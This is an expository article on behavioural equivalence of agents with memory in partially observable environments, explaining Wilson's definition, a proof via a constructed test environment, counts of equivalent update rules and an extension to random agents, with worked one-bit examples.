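# Behavioural equivalence of agents: when different update rules produce the same behaviour

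## Agents with memory and one round of interaction

In reinforcement learning and control theory, an agent is a system that repeatedly picks an action and receives an observation from its environment. Usually the agent never sees the environment's full state. A delivery robot, for example, sees only one corridor at a time. Such an agent has to remember something from earlier rounds, so its design has two parts, a policy that picks actions and an update rule that rewrites the memory. Two programmers can write very different update rules for the same job, and behavioural equivalence is a criterion for when two such agents count as the same. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (Wilson, 2025) sets out this criterion as a step towards its larger result, a correspondence between AI agents and a class of functions from the foundations of physics.

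### The environment and the agent

The criterion uses four sets: the actions A the agent can take, the observations Ω it can receive, the states M of its memory, and the states S of the environment, which are hidden from the agent.

Three functions describe the environment. Each takes an action a and the current hidden state s:

- the transition function T: A × S → S gives the next hidden state;
- the observation function O: A × S → Ω gives what the agent gets to see;
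- the reward function R: A × S → ℝ≥0 gives a number, zero or more, that scores the action.

The standard name for this object is a deterministic partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It is Markov because the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and it is partially observable because the agent receives O(a, s) rather than s itself.

Two functions describe the agent:

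- the policy π: M → A picks an action from the current memory state;
- the update rule U: M × A × Ω → M gives the next memory state from the current one, the action just taken and the observation just received.

An agent is the pair (π, U). The update rule U does not take the reward as an input, so a designer who wants the agent to react to its rewards has to include them in the observation.

"Memory" here includes more than a record of past events. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) count everything about the agent as part of its state, including the weights of its neural network. On this reading, learning is one way of changing memory, and π and U stay fixed for the agent's lifetime, even in learning systems such as DeepMind's game players DQN and MuZero.

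Wilson leaves chance out for simplicity, while most of the literature allows random policies and random updates. Leaving it out can limit how well an agent performs. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, describe a three-state environment with uninformative observations in which an agent without memory does best by randomly taking one of its two actions about 39% of the time, and no deterministic agent without memory can match it.

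### One round

Suppose the memory is in state m and the environment in state s. One round then runs as follows.

1. The agent acts: a = π(m).
2. The environment responds. Its state becomes s′ = T(a, s), and it returns the observation o = O(a, s) and the reward r = R(a, s).
3. The agent updates its memory: m′ = U(m, a, o).

Taken together, these steps turn a pair (m, s) into a triple (m′, s′, r). This is the one-round map, a function from M × S to M × S × ℝ≥0. Substituting each step into the next gives

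- m′ = U(m, π(m), O(π(m), s))
- s′ = T(π(m), s)
- r = R(π(m), s)

This map depends on both the agent and the environment. Once both are fixed, the starting pair (m₀, s₀) determines the entire run, because the new memory and hidden state from each round are the input to the next.

The agent acts first here, before it has observed anything. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) use the same order in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* and call it a convenience with no real consequences. For an agent that needs an observation before it acts, Wilson adds an opening round with reward 0, whose only purpose is to provide that observation.

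To score a run, fix a number of rounds N, called the horizon, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The cumulative reward is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_N.

If the starting state of the environment is uncertain, Wilson averages this sum over a probability distribution on S. The starting memory m₀ is fixed by the set-up.

### Why a hidden state calls for memory

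An agent whose memory has only one possible state always takes the same action, because π always receives the same input. It soon does badly at most tasks. Remembering only the latest observation is often not enough either. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the game Battleship in which the player learns only whether the last shot hit. Without a record of earlier shots, the player cannot tell which squares are still worth firing at. A grid of past hits and misses holds all the information the observations provide, though it still does not give the positions of the ships.

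Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this intuition in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* Suppose two hidden situations look identical at some point but call for different actions there. Suppose also that every near-optimal agent reaches that point with at least some minimum probability, and that a wrong action there reduces performance by at least some minimum amount. Then any agent that does well enough in both situations must have different distributions over memory states in the two. This is because the policy depends only on the memory, so equal memories produce equal actions, which are wrong in one of the two situations. The theorem holds for any way of turning histories into memory states.

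How much does a shortage of memory cost? Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, compute it exactly for a tracking task. A target moves at random around a ring of K positions, and the agent earns 1 in each round in which it names the right position. With probability q the sensor reports the position. Otherwise it reports only how far the target has just moved, and the agent has to add that to a position it remembers. (These agents read the current observation before acting, as well as their memory.) If readings never fail and 2ᴮ divides K, the best agent with B bits of memory falls short of perfect tracking by

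γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) × (1 − 2ᴮ/K).

With eight positions, q = 1/2 and γ = 0.9, perfect tracking has a value of 10 over an endless run. An agent with two bits of memory gets 2.25 less than that, while one with three bits, enough to store any of the eight positions, gets the full 10.

### Histories as memory

In much of the literature, a policy is a function from histories to actions, with no separate memory. A history is the list of all action-observation pairs so far. This is a special case of the pair (π, U) in which M is the set of all such lists, the initial memory is the empty list, and U(h, a, o) is h with (a, o) appended. Papers that use histories usually leave this update rule unstated.

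An agent that keeps its full history can do whatever any other agent can do, because it loses no information. But the history grows every round and computers have finite storage. Abel, Barreto and colleagues define bounded agents by this limit, requiring M to be finite. Sinha and Mahajan list several ways to store less. The agent can keep a window of the last few observations and actions, known in reinforcement learning as frame stacking. It can also be a finite automaton, or hold a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the history. A belief state is sufficient for optimal action, but computing it requires a model of the environment.

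Conversely, every agent with memory defines a policy on histories, because starting from m₀ and applying U once for each pair in a history determines the memory state. But a well-defined summary of histories may have no update rule that maintains it. Suppose an agent's only memory is one bit, meant to hold the second-to-last observation. When a new observation arrives, the bit should switch to the observation just before it, but the agent never stored that observation, so no function U on that single bit can maintain the summary.

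### Where the formulation comes from

Wilson takes the agent-state formulation from earlier work, including *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* by Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021). They start from the practical constraint that an agent with bounded memory and bounded computation per step cannot keep reprocessing a growing history, so it has to update a state incrementally. Their example is a service station that holds at most one customer and can work fast or slowly. Each customer pays $1 on arrival, and fast service costs $0.50 per step. The agent observes arrivals and departures, and one bit of its state records whether a customer is present. When nobody arrives or leaves, the bit has to keep its old value, so this update rule needs the old memory as an input.

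The idea is older than the name. Sinha and Mahajan, who bring several strands of it together, note that researchers had proposed such a formulation many times before. Another common term is "finite-state controller", whose memory states are called "nodes". Authors differ on which inputs the update takes. In *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), the next node depends on the current node, the action and the observation, as in Wilson's U. The policy graphs in *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013) have arcs only for observations, so the update does not take the action as an input.

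The same two functions appear in 2026 work on agents built from large language models. By default, such an agent appends every action and observation to the text that the model reads, which is the history update again. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model fixed and searches for a short deterministic program to replace this update rule. The resulting programs cut the model's input by up to 71% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and by up to 57% on the science tasks of ScienceWorld, with no detectable change in the success rate. *PABU* (2026) trains the update rule and starts the memory from the user's request. *EvoMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, also writes the update as a function U, but its policy reads the interaction history as well as the memory, so it does not quite fit the pair (π,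 U). In planning for teams, *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives each agent a small fixed number of memory states and reports better results as that number grows.

### Two agents on one bit

In the smallest interesting case, the agent's sets M, A and Ω are all {0, 1}. Let the policy be π(m) = m, so that the agent plays the bit in its memory. We compare two update rules for this agent.

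- The copying agent has U(m, a, o) = o. It stores the observation.
- The cancelling agent has U(m, a, o) = o XOR a XOR m. It stores 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the copying agent runs on a machine with two buttons, 0 and 1, and three hidden stages, 0, 1 and 2. The correct button is 0 at stage 0 and 1 at stages 1 and 2. Pressing the correct button at stage s gives a reward of s + 1 and moves the machine to the next stage, with stage 0 following stage 2. Pressing the wrong button gives no reward and leaves the stage unchanged. After each press, a light shows the correct button for the stage the machine is now in.

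Start the copying agent with memory 1 and the machine at stage 0.

| Round | m | s | a | o | r | m′ | s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In round 1 the agent presses the wrong button, earns nothing, and stores the light's 0. It presses the right button in every later round. With γ = 0.9, its cumulative reward over the three rounds is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52. If it had started with memory 0, it would have pressed the right button every time and earned 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 = 5.23, the most any agent can earn here in three rounds. An agent that always presses button 0 earns 1 and then nothing, and one that always presses button 1 never leaves stage 0.

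The cancelling agent looks different from the copying agent. Its rule reads all three inputs, while the copying agent's rule ignores two of them. The copying agent can be drawn directly as a policy graph with arcs for observations only, but the cancelling agent's rule, as it stands, cannot. If each rule is written as a table with one row for every combination of m, a and o, the two tables disagree in four of the eight rows. For m = 0, a = 1 and o = 0, for instance, the copying agent's table has 0 and the cancelling agent's has 1. Is there an environment, and a starting state in it, where this disagreement would show?

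## The definition: the same result in every environment

The copying and cancelling agents produce the same result in every environment. The proof starts from an exact definition of behavioural equivalence and reduces it to a comparison of the two update tables. Checking environments one at a time could not prove the equivalence, because the set of hidden states S can be any set.

### Definition 4.1

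Two agents (π₁, U₁) and (π₂, U₂) with the same memory space M, actions A and observations Ω are behaviourally equivalent if their one-round maps are the same function in every environment. This means that if both agents start a round from any memory state m and hidden state s, they end it with the same new memory, new hidden state and reward.

This is Definition 4.1 in the current version of Wilson's paper. It goes back to the first version, *On Decision-Making Agents and Higher-Order Causal Processes* (Wilson, 2025), which also spells it out as three equations. They must hold for all environments, all m and all s:

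- T(π₁(m), s) = T(π₂(m), s), the state clause;
- R(π₁(m), s) = R(π₂(m), s), the reward clause;
- U₁(m, π₁(m), O(π₁(m), s)) = U₂(m, π₂(m), O(π₂(m), s)), the memory clause.

None of the three requires the agents to take the same action, and in a single environment they might not. If a machine ignores its buttons, an agent that always presses 0 and an agent that always presses 1 get identical results. Requiring the same result in every environment distinguishes these agents, because some other machine reacts differently to the two buttons.

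All of these environments respond only to the actions the agent actually takes. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, also allow environments that simulate the agent, and prove that these can give different rewards to agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment. A later section covers how equivalence depends on the choice of environments.

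The definition requires two functions to be equal, so it follows directly that every agent is equivalent to itself, that the order of the two agents makes no difference, and that two agents equivalent to a third are equivalent to each other. Agents therefore fall into separate classes, and the next section counts how many agents share a class.

### A test that mentions no environment

The definition amounts to a test on the agents alone. Two agents are behaviourally equivalent exactly when

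1. π₁(m) = π₂(m) for every m, and
2. U₁(m, π(m), o) = U₂(m, π(m), o) for every m and every o, where π is the policy they share.

The second condition covers only the rows of the update table where a is the action the policy picks in memory state m. The other rows can hold anything.

Wilson proves this result as a statement about process functions, which are covered in a later section. The test on tables is a direct translation of that statement.

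One direction follows by substitution. Suppose two agents pass the test. They take the same action π(m), so the state and reward clauses hold in any environment. They also receive the same observation o = O(π(m), s), so by the second condition they store the same new memory, which gives the memory clause. The last calculation in Wilson's appendix gives this direction, showing that an agent's one-round map depends on the agent only through π(m) and U(m, π(m), o).

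### One environment that separates them all

To prove the other direction, Wilson assumes that two agents are equivalent and uses a single, specially built environment to show that they pass the test.

Its hidden states are pairs (o, a′) of an observation and an action, so S = Ω × A. One can picture such a state as a card with two fields. When the agent acts, the environment shows it the observation in the first field. It then replaces that observation with a fixed one, o*, and writes the agent's action into the second field. As functions:

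- O(a, (o, a′)) = o
- T(a, (o, a′)) = (o*, a)
- R(a, (o, a′)) = 1

The proof then goes as follows.

1. Pick any memory state m and any observation o. Start both agents with memory m, and the environment in state (o, a′), where a′ can be any action.
2. The agent (π₁, U₁) plays π₁(m) and observes o. Its round ends with memory U₁(m, π₁(m), o), hidden state (o*, π₁(m)) and reward 1.
3. The agent (π₂, U₂) plays π₂(m) and also observes o, since the observation does not depend on the action. Its round ends with memory U₂(m, π₂(m), o), hidden state (o*, π₂(m)) and reward 1.
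4. The agents are equivalent, so the hidden states are equal: (o*, π₁(m)) = (o*, π₂(m)). Hence π₁(m) = π₂(m).
5. The new memories are equal too, so U₁(m, π₁(m), o) = U₂(m, π₂(m), o). By step 4, the two actions in this equation are the same action.
6. Since m and o were arbitrary, both conditions of the test hold.

The card's first field lets the person running the comparison choose which observation the agent will get by choosing the starting state. The second field makes the action part of the hidden state, because the definition compares hidden states but never actions.

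The proof uses equivalence only in the card environment. Combined with the substitution argument, this gives a stronger result than the paper states. For given sets A and Ω, if two agents have the same one-round map in the card environment, they have the same one-round map in every environment.

A single run is not enough to show that two agents are equivalent. After the first round the card always shows o*, so even a long run from one starting state may never produce the observation on which they differ. The comparison has to start from every pair of memory and hidden state, as the definition requires.

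### The copying and cancelling agents

The copying agent and the cancelling agent share the policy π(m) = m, so they meet the first condition. The second condition has four cases to check, one for each pair of m and o, and a = m in all four.

| m | o | a = π(m) | Copying agent stores o | Cancelling agent stores o XOR a XOR m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 XOR 0 XOR 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 XOR 0 XOR 0 = 1 |
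| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 XOR 1 XOR 1 = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 XOR 1 XOR 1 = 1 |

The agents agree in all four cases, so they are behaviourally equivalent. The action always equals the memory bit, so the two cancel out and leave o. The full tables disagree only in the four rows where a ≠ m, such as m = 0, a = 1, o = 0, and an agent that plays its own memory bit never uses those rows.

Under another policy, the same two update rules produce different behaviour. Suppose both agents play the opposite of their bit, π(m) = 1 − m. Then a XOR m is always 1, so the cancelling rule stores the opposite of o, while the copying rule still stores o. The agents now store different bits in all four cases. Equivalence is therefore a relation between whole agents, and calling two update rules equivalent makes sense only for a given policy.

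### From one round to whole runs

The definition compares single rounds, but designers usually care about whole runs and total reward. A short induction, which Wilson does not write out, extends equivalence from one round to a whole run.

If two agents have the same one-round map in a given environment and both start from the same pair (m₀, s₀), then after t rounds they have the same memory mₜ, their environments are in the same hidden state sₜ, and they have received the same rewards r₁, …, rₜ.

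- For t = 0 this is just the shared start.
- Suppose it holds after t rounds. Both agents enter the next round from (mₜ, sₜ). Their one-round maps are equal, so both get the same mₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁ and rₜ₊₁, and the claim holds after t + 1 rounds.

If two agents receive equal rewards in every round, their cumulative rewards are equal for every horizon N and every discount factor γ. If the starting state is uncertain, their average cumulative rewards are also equal, because the sums agree for each starting state. The same holds for endless runs, which Wilson's first version uses to score agents, because all the partial sums agree.

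The argument doesn't depend on discounting. Abel and colleagues allow performance to be some other statistic of future rewards, such as the long-run average, and two equivalent agents score the same on that too. On the button machine of the previous section, the copying agent earns 2.52 in three rounds from memory 1 and stage 0, so we know without running the cancelling agent that it earns the same.

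### What each clause does

At least one clause of the definition, the reward clause, is redundant. If the state clause holds in every environment, the policies must be equal, and equal actions in the same hidden state earn equal rewards. The proof above doesn't use the reward clause, which holds trivially because every reward in the card environment is 1.

With finitely many actions one could just as well keep the reward clause and drop the state clause. Number the actions and consider an environment that pays each action its own number. Equal rewards then mean equal actions. Either clause is enough to compare policies, as long as the definition ranges over all environments. (In an environment with one hidden state, such as a row of slot machines with fixed payouts, the state clause is empty and only the reward can give a difference away.)

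The memory clause alone often forces the two agents to choose the same action. It does so at any memory state m where either agent's next memory depends on the observation. Suppose π₁(m) ≠ π₂(m). For any two observations o and o′, some environment returns o after π₁(m) and o′ after π₂(m), so the memory clause requires U₁(m, π₁(m), o) = U₂(m, π₂(m), o′). Since this holds for every o and o′, both agents must move from m to the same next memory whatever they observe.

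But the other two clauses cannot replace it, even together. For example, two agents on one bit may both always play 0, so that π(m) = 0 for both values of m.

- The recorder has U(m, a, o) = o.
- The eraser has U(m, a, o) = 0.

These two constant agents press 0 in every round, so in any environment they pass through the same hidden states and collect the same rewards. They are still not equivalent, because they fail the test at o = 1, where the recorder stores 1 and the eraser stores 0. For example, in the card environment with o* = 0, starting from memory 0 and state (1, 1), both agents end the round in state (0, 0) with reward 1, but the recorder's memory is 1 and the eraser's is 0.

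Equivalent agents earn the same return in every environment, but the constant agents show that agents with the same return in every environment need not be equivalent.

### Does memory count as behaviour?

The memory clause makes the recorder and the eraser count as different in behaviour, even though no environment can ever react to the difference. Without the clause, a one-round definition would compare only policies and miss differences that appear a round later. Suppose the recorder and the eraser instead have the policy π(m) = m. From any shared start, they take the same action in round 1, so the new hidden states and rewards agree. But if the observation is 1, the recorder plays 1 in round 2 and the eraser plays 0. With the memory clause, the definition already distinguishes them in round 1. The induction would also fail without the clause, because its second step needs both agents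 to enter each round with the same memory.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same dependence in language-model agents, where what an agent writes to memory shapes its later decisions and one bad entry can do damage for many steps. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) includes self-updating in its definition of an agent, alongside how the agent selects actions.

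Some designs go further and treat writing to memory as an action. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling give an agent actions that set and clear bits in an external memory, which it reads together with its observations. In one of their test problems, a cart shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point but cannot see whether it is loaded. It needs one bit of memory to determine which way to drive, and it sets that bit at the unloading point and clears it at the loading point. In *The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the agent picks one action that changes the environment and one that changes the memory at each step.

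If the cart's bit were a switch on the warehouse wall, it would be part of the hidden state, and the state clause would compare it. Counting memory as behaviour avoids the strange result that two carts stop behaving differently merely because someone moved the switch from the wall into the cart.

Most established usage, by contrast, compares agents by their actions alone. Abel and colleagues first define an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, and deliberately leave out the mechanism that produces them. Under that first definition, the recorder and the eraser are the same agent. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) also consider only actions in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. Their model of an agent puts two histories in the same state if they lead to the same predictions of future actions for every sequence of future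 observations. For the recorder and the eraser, every history leads to the prediction "0 forever", so each agent has only one state in this model, and the bit is not represented.

The term "behavioural equivalence" refers to different relations in different papers, and it has an earlier and looser meaning. In *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, Zeng and Doshi (2014) consider an agent that holds many candidate models of another agent. They call two models behaviourally equivalent if both predict the same behaviour, however different their descriptions, and trace the concept to work from 2006. The first agent's best plan depends only on what the other agent will do, so it can keep one model from each equivalence class and discard the rest. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) applies the term to hidden states, possibly of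 two different POMDPs, rather than to agents.

Control theory has a term for each side of this dispute. *Behavioral Systems Theory Meets Machine Learning* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses "full behaviour" for the set of a system's possible trajectories, including its internal variables, and "manifest behaviour" for the same set without those variables. Wilson's definition compares full behaviour, but the recorder and the eraser have the same manifest behaviour.

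The memory clause also covers memory states that a particular run never enters. A third constant agent, which always plays 0 and leaves its bit unchanged, never differs from the eraser if both start with memory 0. But the definition requires them to match when both start with memory 1 too, and in that case they differ after one round. The clause also requires memories to match exactly, so two language-model agents that store the notes "door locked" and "the door is locked" are in different memory states, even if they would act on the two notes in the same way.

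This strictness is useful for replacing one agent's program with another's in the middle of a run. If the agents are equivalent, the new program can take over the old memory contents at any moment without changing the rest of the run. One could even alternate between the copying and cancelling rules from round to round. This isn't guaranteed for agents that only act alike. Take an agent that stores the opposite of each observation and plays the opposite of its bit. If it starts with the opposite bit from the copying agent, it acts exactly like the copying agent. But if it takes over the copying agent's memory halfway through a run, its next action is the opposite of what the copying agent would have played.

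Swapping the recorder and the eraser would do no harm, since their policy never reads the bit. The memory clause still separates them, but the difference matters only if something else reads the memory, such as another program that takes it over at the end of the run. If nothing does, the looser notions that ignore memory, which a later section compares, fit the ordinary sense of "behaviour" better.

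## Why different update rules can behave alike

The copying rule and the cancelling rule differ only in entries that are never used by an agent whose action always equals its memory bit. Every deterministic agent with more than one available action has such unused entries. Its update rule U has an entry U(m, a, o) for every action a, but its policy picks only one action in each memory state m.

### Used and unused entries

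An entry U(m, a, o) is used if a = π(m) and unused otherwise. For the one-bit policy π(m) = m, the eight entries divide as follows, with each row covering two entries, one for each observation o.

| m | a | Entries | Copying rule stores | Cancelling rule stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | used | o | o |
| 0 | 1 | unused | o | the opposite of o |
| 1 | 0 | unused | o | the opposite of o |
| 1 | 1 | used | o | o |

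The policy determines which entries are used. Under π(m) = 1 − m, the two middle rows would be the used ones.

The reduced agent is what remains after we delete the unused entries. It is the pair (π, δ), where

δ(m, o) = U(m, π(m), o).

Two agents are behaviourally equivalent exactly when they have the same reduced agent, which restates the test from the previous section. The copying and cancelling agents both have δ(m, o) = o, because a and m cancel in the cancelling rule whenever a = m.

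Game theorists have long described players, in effect, as reduced agents. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies two players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player is a machine whose next state depends on its current state and the opponent's move, but not on its own move. One example is "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's last move. If 0 means cooperate, 1 means defect and the observation is the opponent's move, this machine is the copying agent started with memory 0. The cancelling agent therefore also plays tit for tat, although it has a very different update rule.

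Another of Rubinstein's machines, the "grim" strategy, cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. A common variant cooperates only as long as both players have cooperated. Their update rules differ only in the case where the machine defects in its cooperative state and the opponent cooperates. Rubinstein's version then stays in the cooperative state, while the variant switches to permanent defection. But both machines always cooperate in the cooperative state, so this case never occurs and they behave identically.

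### Why the observations are enough

Deleting the unused entries loses nothing because a deterministic agent's design, starting memory and observations determine all its actions. The first action is π(m₀). After the first observation o₁, the memory is δ(m₀, o₁), which determines the second action, and so on. Neyman uses the same fact in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* for strategies in repeated games. Players in these games remember their own moves as well as everyone else's, but each equivalence class of strategies, which he calls a "reduced strategy", corresponds to a function of the other players' moves only.

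In *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011), Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis apply the idea to policies based on histories. Their example is the two-agent tiger problem, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. In each round, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens, and then hears a sound from the left or from the right. A three-round plan that covers every history of actions and observations needs 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 entries. Most of those histories contain an action that the plan rules out, so the plan can cover observation histories alone, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 entries. The number of possible plans for one agent then falls from 3⁴³, about 3 × 10²⁰, to 3⁷ = 2,187. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) gives a complete three-round policy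 as a list of seven actions.

### Counting the agents in a class

When the sets of memory states, actions and observations are finite, with sizes |M|, |A| and |Ω|, we can count how many agents behave alike.

- A policy picks one of |A| actions in each of |M| memory states, so there are |A|^|M| policies.
- An update rule has |M||A||Ω| entries, and each can hold any of |M| memory states. The number of agents is therefore |A|^|M| × |M|^(|M||A||Ω|).
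- A reduced agent has the same choice of policies but only |M||Ω| entries for memory. The number of classes is therefore |A|^|M| × |M|^(|M||Ω|).

Dividing the number of agents by the number of classes gives the size of a class:

|M|^(|M|(|A| − 1)|Ω|).

The exponent is the number of unused entries. All classes have the same size, because every policy leaves the same number of entries unused, and we can fill them however we like without leaving the class.

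| | One bit each for memory, action and observation | 10 memory states, 4 actions, 5 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the update rule | 8 | 200 |
| Used entries | 4 | 50 |
| Unused entries | 4 | 150 |
| Agents | 1,024 | about 10²⁰⁶ |
| Classes | 64 | about 10⁵⁶ |
| Agents in each class | 16 | 10¹⁵⁰ |

The copying and cancelling agents are two of 16 agents that behave the same way. They differ in all four unused entries, the most that any two of the 16 can differ.

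An agent uses only one in every |A| entries of its update table, so the more actions it has, the larger the share of the table that has no effect. An agent with 100 actions uses 1% of its entries. An agent with a single action uses all of them and is alone in its class. An agent with a single memory state is also alone in its class, because every entry of its update rule must be that state.

These counts treat an agent as a pair of functions. Two programs that compute the same functions in different ways count as one agent, so the number of programs that behave alike is larger still.

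*Sequential Games* (2026), part of a game theory textbook, gives a similar count for strategies. It calls two strategies of a player "behaviorally equivalent" if they allow the same situations to arise and prescribe the same actions in them, and proves that this holds exactly when they lead to the same course of play against all opponents. The size of a class of equivalent strategies is the product of the numbers of actions available in the situations that those strategies prevent. In one of its games, a referee puts a dollar on the table and player 1 either takes it, which ends the game, or leaves it. If player 1 leaves it, the referee adds a dollar and player 2 gets the same choice, and so on up to four dollars. Player 1 has at most two turns, and so has four strategies. "Take, then take" and "take, then leave" are equivalent because the first take ends the game, so there are three classes.

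The two counts differ because a game starts at a fixed point, while Wilson's definition lets the memory start in any state. In a game, a strategy can rule out whole situations, and its choices in those situations don't affect behaviour. Under Wilson's definition, every entry of the policy affects behaviour, as do |Ω| entries of the update rule for each memory state. If the starting memory were fixed at m₀, the entries for memory states that the agent cannot reach from m₀ would not affect behaviour, and the equivalence classes would be larger.

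### A standard representative

Each class contains exactly one agent whose update rule ignores the action. To construct it from any member (π, U), keep the policy and copy the used entries into the unused ones:

U′(m, a, o) = δ(m, o) for every action a.

U′ agrees with U on the used entries, so the new agent is in the same class. It is the only agent in the class whose rule ignores the action, because such a rule must give the same value for every a, and the used entry fixes that value. Applying the construction to the cancelling agent gives the copying agent.

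Wilson uses this agent to prove that the classes correspond one-to-one to process functions. He notes that translating an agent into a process function and back gives a different agent with the same behaviour, which is the standard representative of its class.

The representative can still record its actions, even though it ignores the action it receives as input, because it can recompute that action from its memory. For an agent that keeps its full history h, the representative appends (π(h), o), the same pair that the original agent appends.

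### When an update rule should still read the action

Many designs pass the action to the update rule, even though every deterministic agent has an equivalent that ignores the action. One reason is that this avoids computing the action again. If the policy is a large language model, the representative just described has to run the model twice in each round, once to act and once to find out what to record.

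A more important reason is that designers often choose the update rule before the policy. Sinha and Mahajan list the search for the best policy under a given update rule as one of three basic questions about agents with memory. During such a search the policy keeps changing, and with it the set of used entries. The cancelling rule shows how much this can matter. There are four policies on one bit, and each gives it a different reduced agent:

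| Policy | Cancelling rule stores | Copying rule stores |
|---|---|---|
| π(m) = m | o | o |
| π(m) = 1 − m | the opposite of o | o |
| π(m) = 0 | o XOR m | o |
| π(m) = 1 | the opposite of o XOR m | o |

The two rules are interchangeable under only one of the four policies, so replacing one with the other before the search might change which agent turns out best.

The belief update is the standard example of an update rule that has to work with any policy. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) writes the usual update as a function of the old belief, the action and the new observation. In the single-agent version of the tiger problem, the belief is the probability that the tiger is on the left. Listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time, so one sound from the left raises the belief from 50% to 85%, and a second raises it to 97%. Opening a door moves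 the tiger to a random side, so the belief has to return to 50%. The update therefore depends on whether the agent listened or opened a door.

Once the policy is fixed, the belief itself contains this information. Suppose the agent opens a door whenever its belief is above 90% or below 10%, and otherwise listens. The reduced rule then needs no action: it resets the belief to 50% if the old belief was outside that range, and otherwise treats the observation as the result of listening. (This environment is random, but the agent is deterministic, so the reduction works in the same way.)

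The reduced rule is correct only for this policy. If a designer later lowers the upper threshold to 80%, the agent starts opening doors at a belief of 85%, and the reduced rule treats the next sound as if the agent had listened. The agent can then reach a belief of 97% about where the tiger is, even though the tiger has just moved at random. The full rule would have handled the change without edits, because it already had the correct, previously unused entry for opening a door at 85%.

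Unused entries can also affect behaviour if an outside party replaces the agent's action (covered in a later section) or if the agent acts at random.

### Agents that act at random

When an agent chooses its actions at random, its past observations no longer determine its past actions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives this as the reason for letting random policies depend on both. In *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025), which is about repeated games, a player's machine draws its action from a distribution that depends on its state, and its random transition depends on that action and the opponent's.

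Wilson treats only deterministic agents, partly to avoid the infinite-dimensional spaces that random agents with histories of any length would require. The definition of equivalence extends naturally to random agents, and the results below follow from this extension. Let π(a | m) be the probability of action a in memory state m, and U(m′ | m, a, o) the probability that the next memory state is m′ after action a and observation o in memory state m. Two random agents on the same finite memory space are equivalent if, in every environment and from every starting memory state m and hidden state s, each combination of new memory, new hidden state and reward has the same probability after one round under both agents.

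The card environment from the previous section again provides the test. Its starting state fixes the observation o, and its new state records the action a. If the memory starts in state m, the probability that the round ends with memory m′ and a card that records a is

π(a | m) × U(m′ | m, a, o).

Suppose two agents (π₁, U₁) and (π₂, U₂) are equivalent.

1. The product above is the same for both agents, for every m, a, o and m′.
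2. Add up the products over all m′. The probabilities of the next memory states sum to 1, which leaves π₁(a | m) = π₂(a | m). The policies are equal.
3. If π(a | m) is positive, divide by it. This gives U₁(m′ | m, a, o) = U₂(m′ | m, a, o).
4. If π(a | m) is zero, both products are zero whatever the update rules contain, so the entries can differ.

Conversely, agents that agree in this way are equivalent, because the probability of an outcome in any environment is a sum of such products over the actions that lead to it. Entries with π(a | m) = 0 add nothing to the sum.

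An entry of a random agent is therefore used if π(a | m) is positive. This matches the earlier definition for a deterministic policy, where only π(m) has positive probability. Making only the update rule random does not change which entries are used. But an agent that tries every action with positive probability has no unused entries, and no other agent is equivalent to it.

Many learning agents are of this kind, because they occasionally try a random action to explore. Suppose the copying and cancelling agents play their memory bit 99% of the time and the opposite bit 1% of the time. On the button machine from the first section, the light always shows the correct button for the next press. If the copying agent slips and presses the wrong button, it still stores the light's signal, so it usually presses the right button in the next round. The cancelling agent stores the opposite of the signal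 after a slip, so it usually presses the wrong button once more before it recovers. Over a long run, the copying agent presses the wrong button in 1% of rounds and the cancelling agent in 1.98%, although the two would behave identically in every environment if they were deterministic.

For random agents, the products π(a | m) × U(m′ | m, a, o) contain exactly the information that affects behaviour, as the pair (π, δ) does for deterministic agents. Sinha and colleagues build their agents from such a joint distribution. Each agent reads its observation and old memory, then draws its action and new memory together. This form has no separate update rule, so it has no unused entries.

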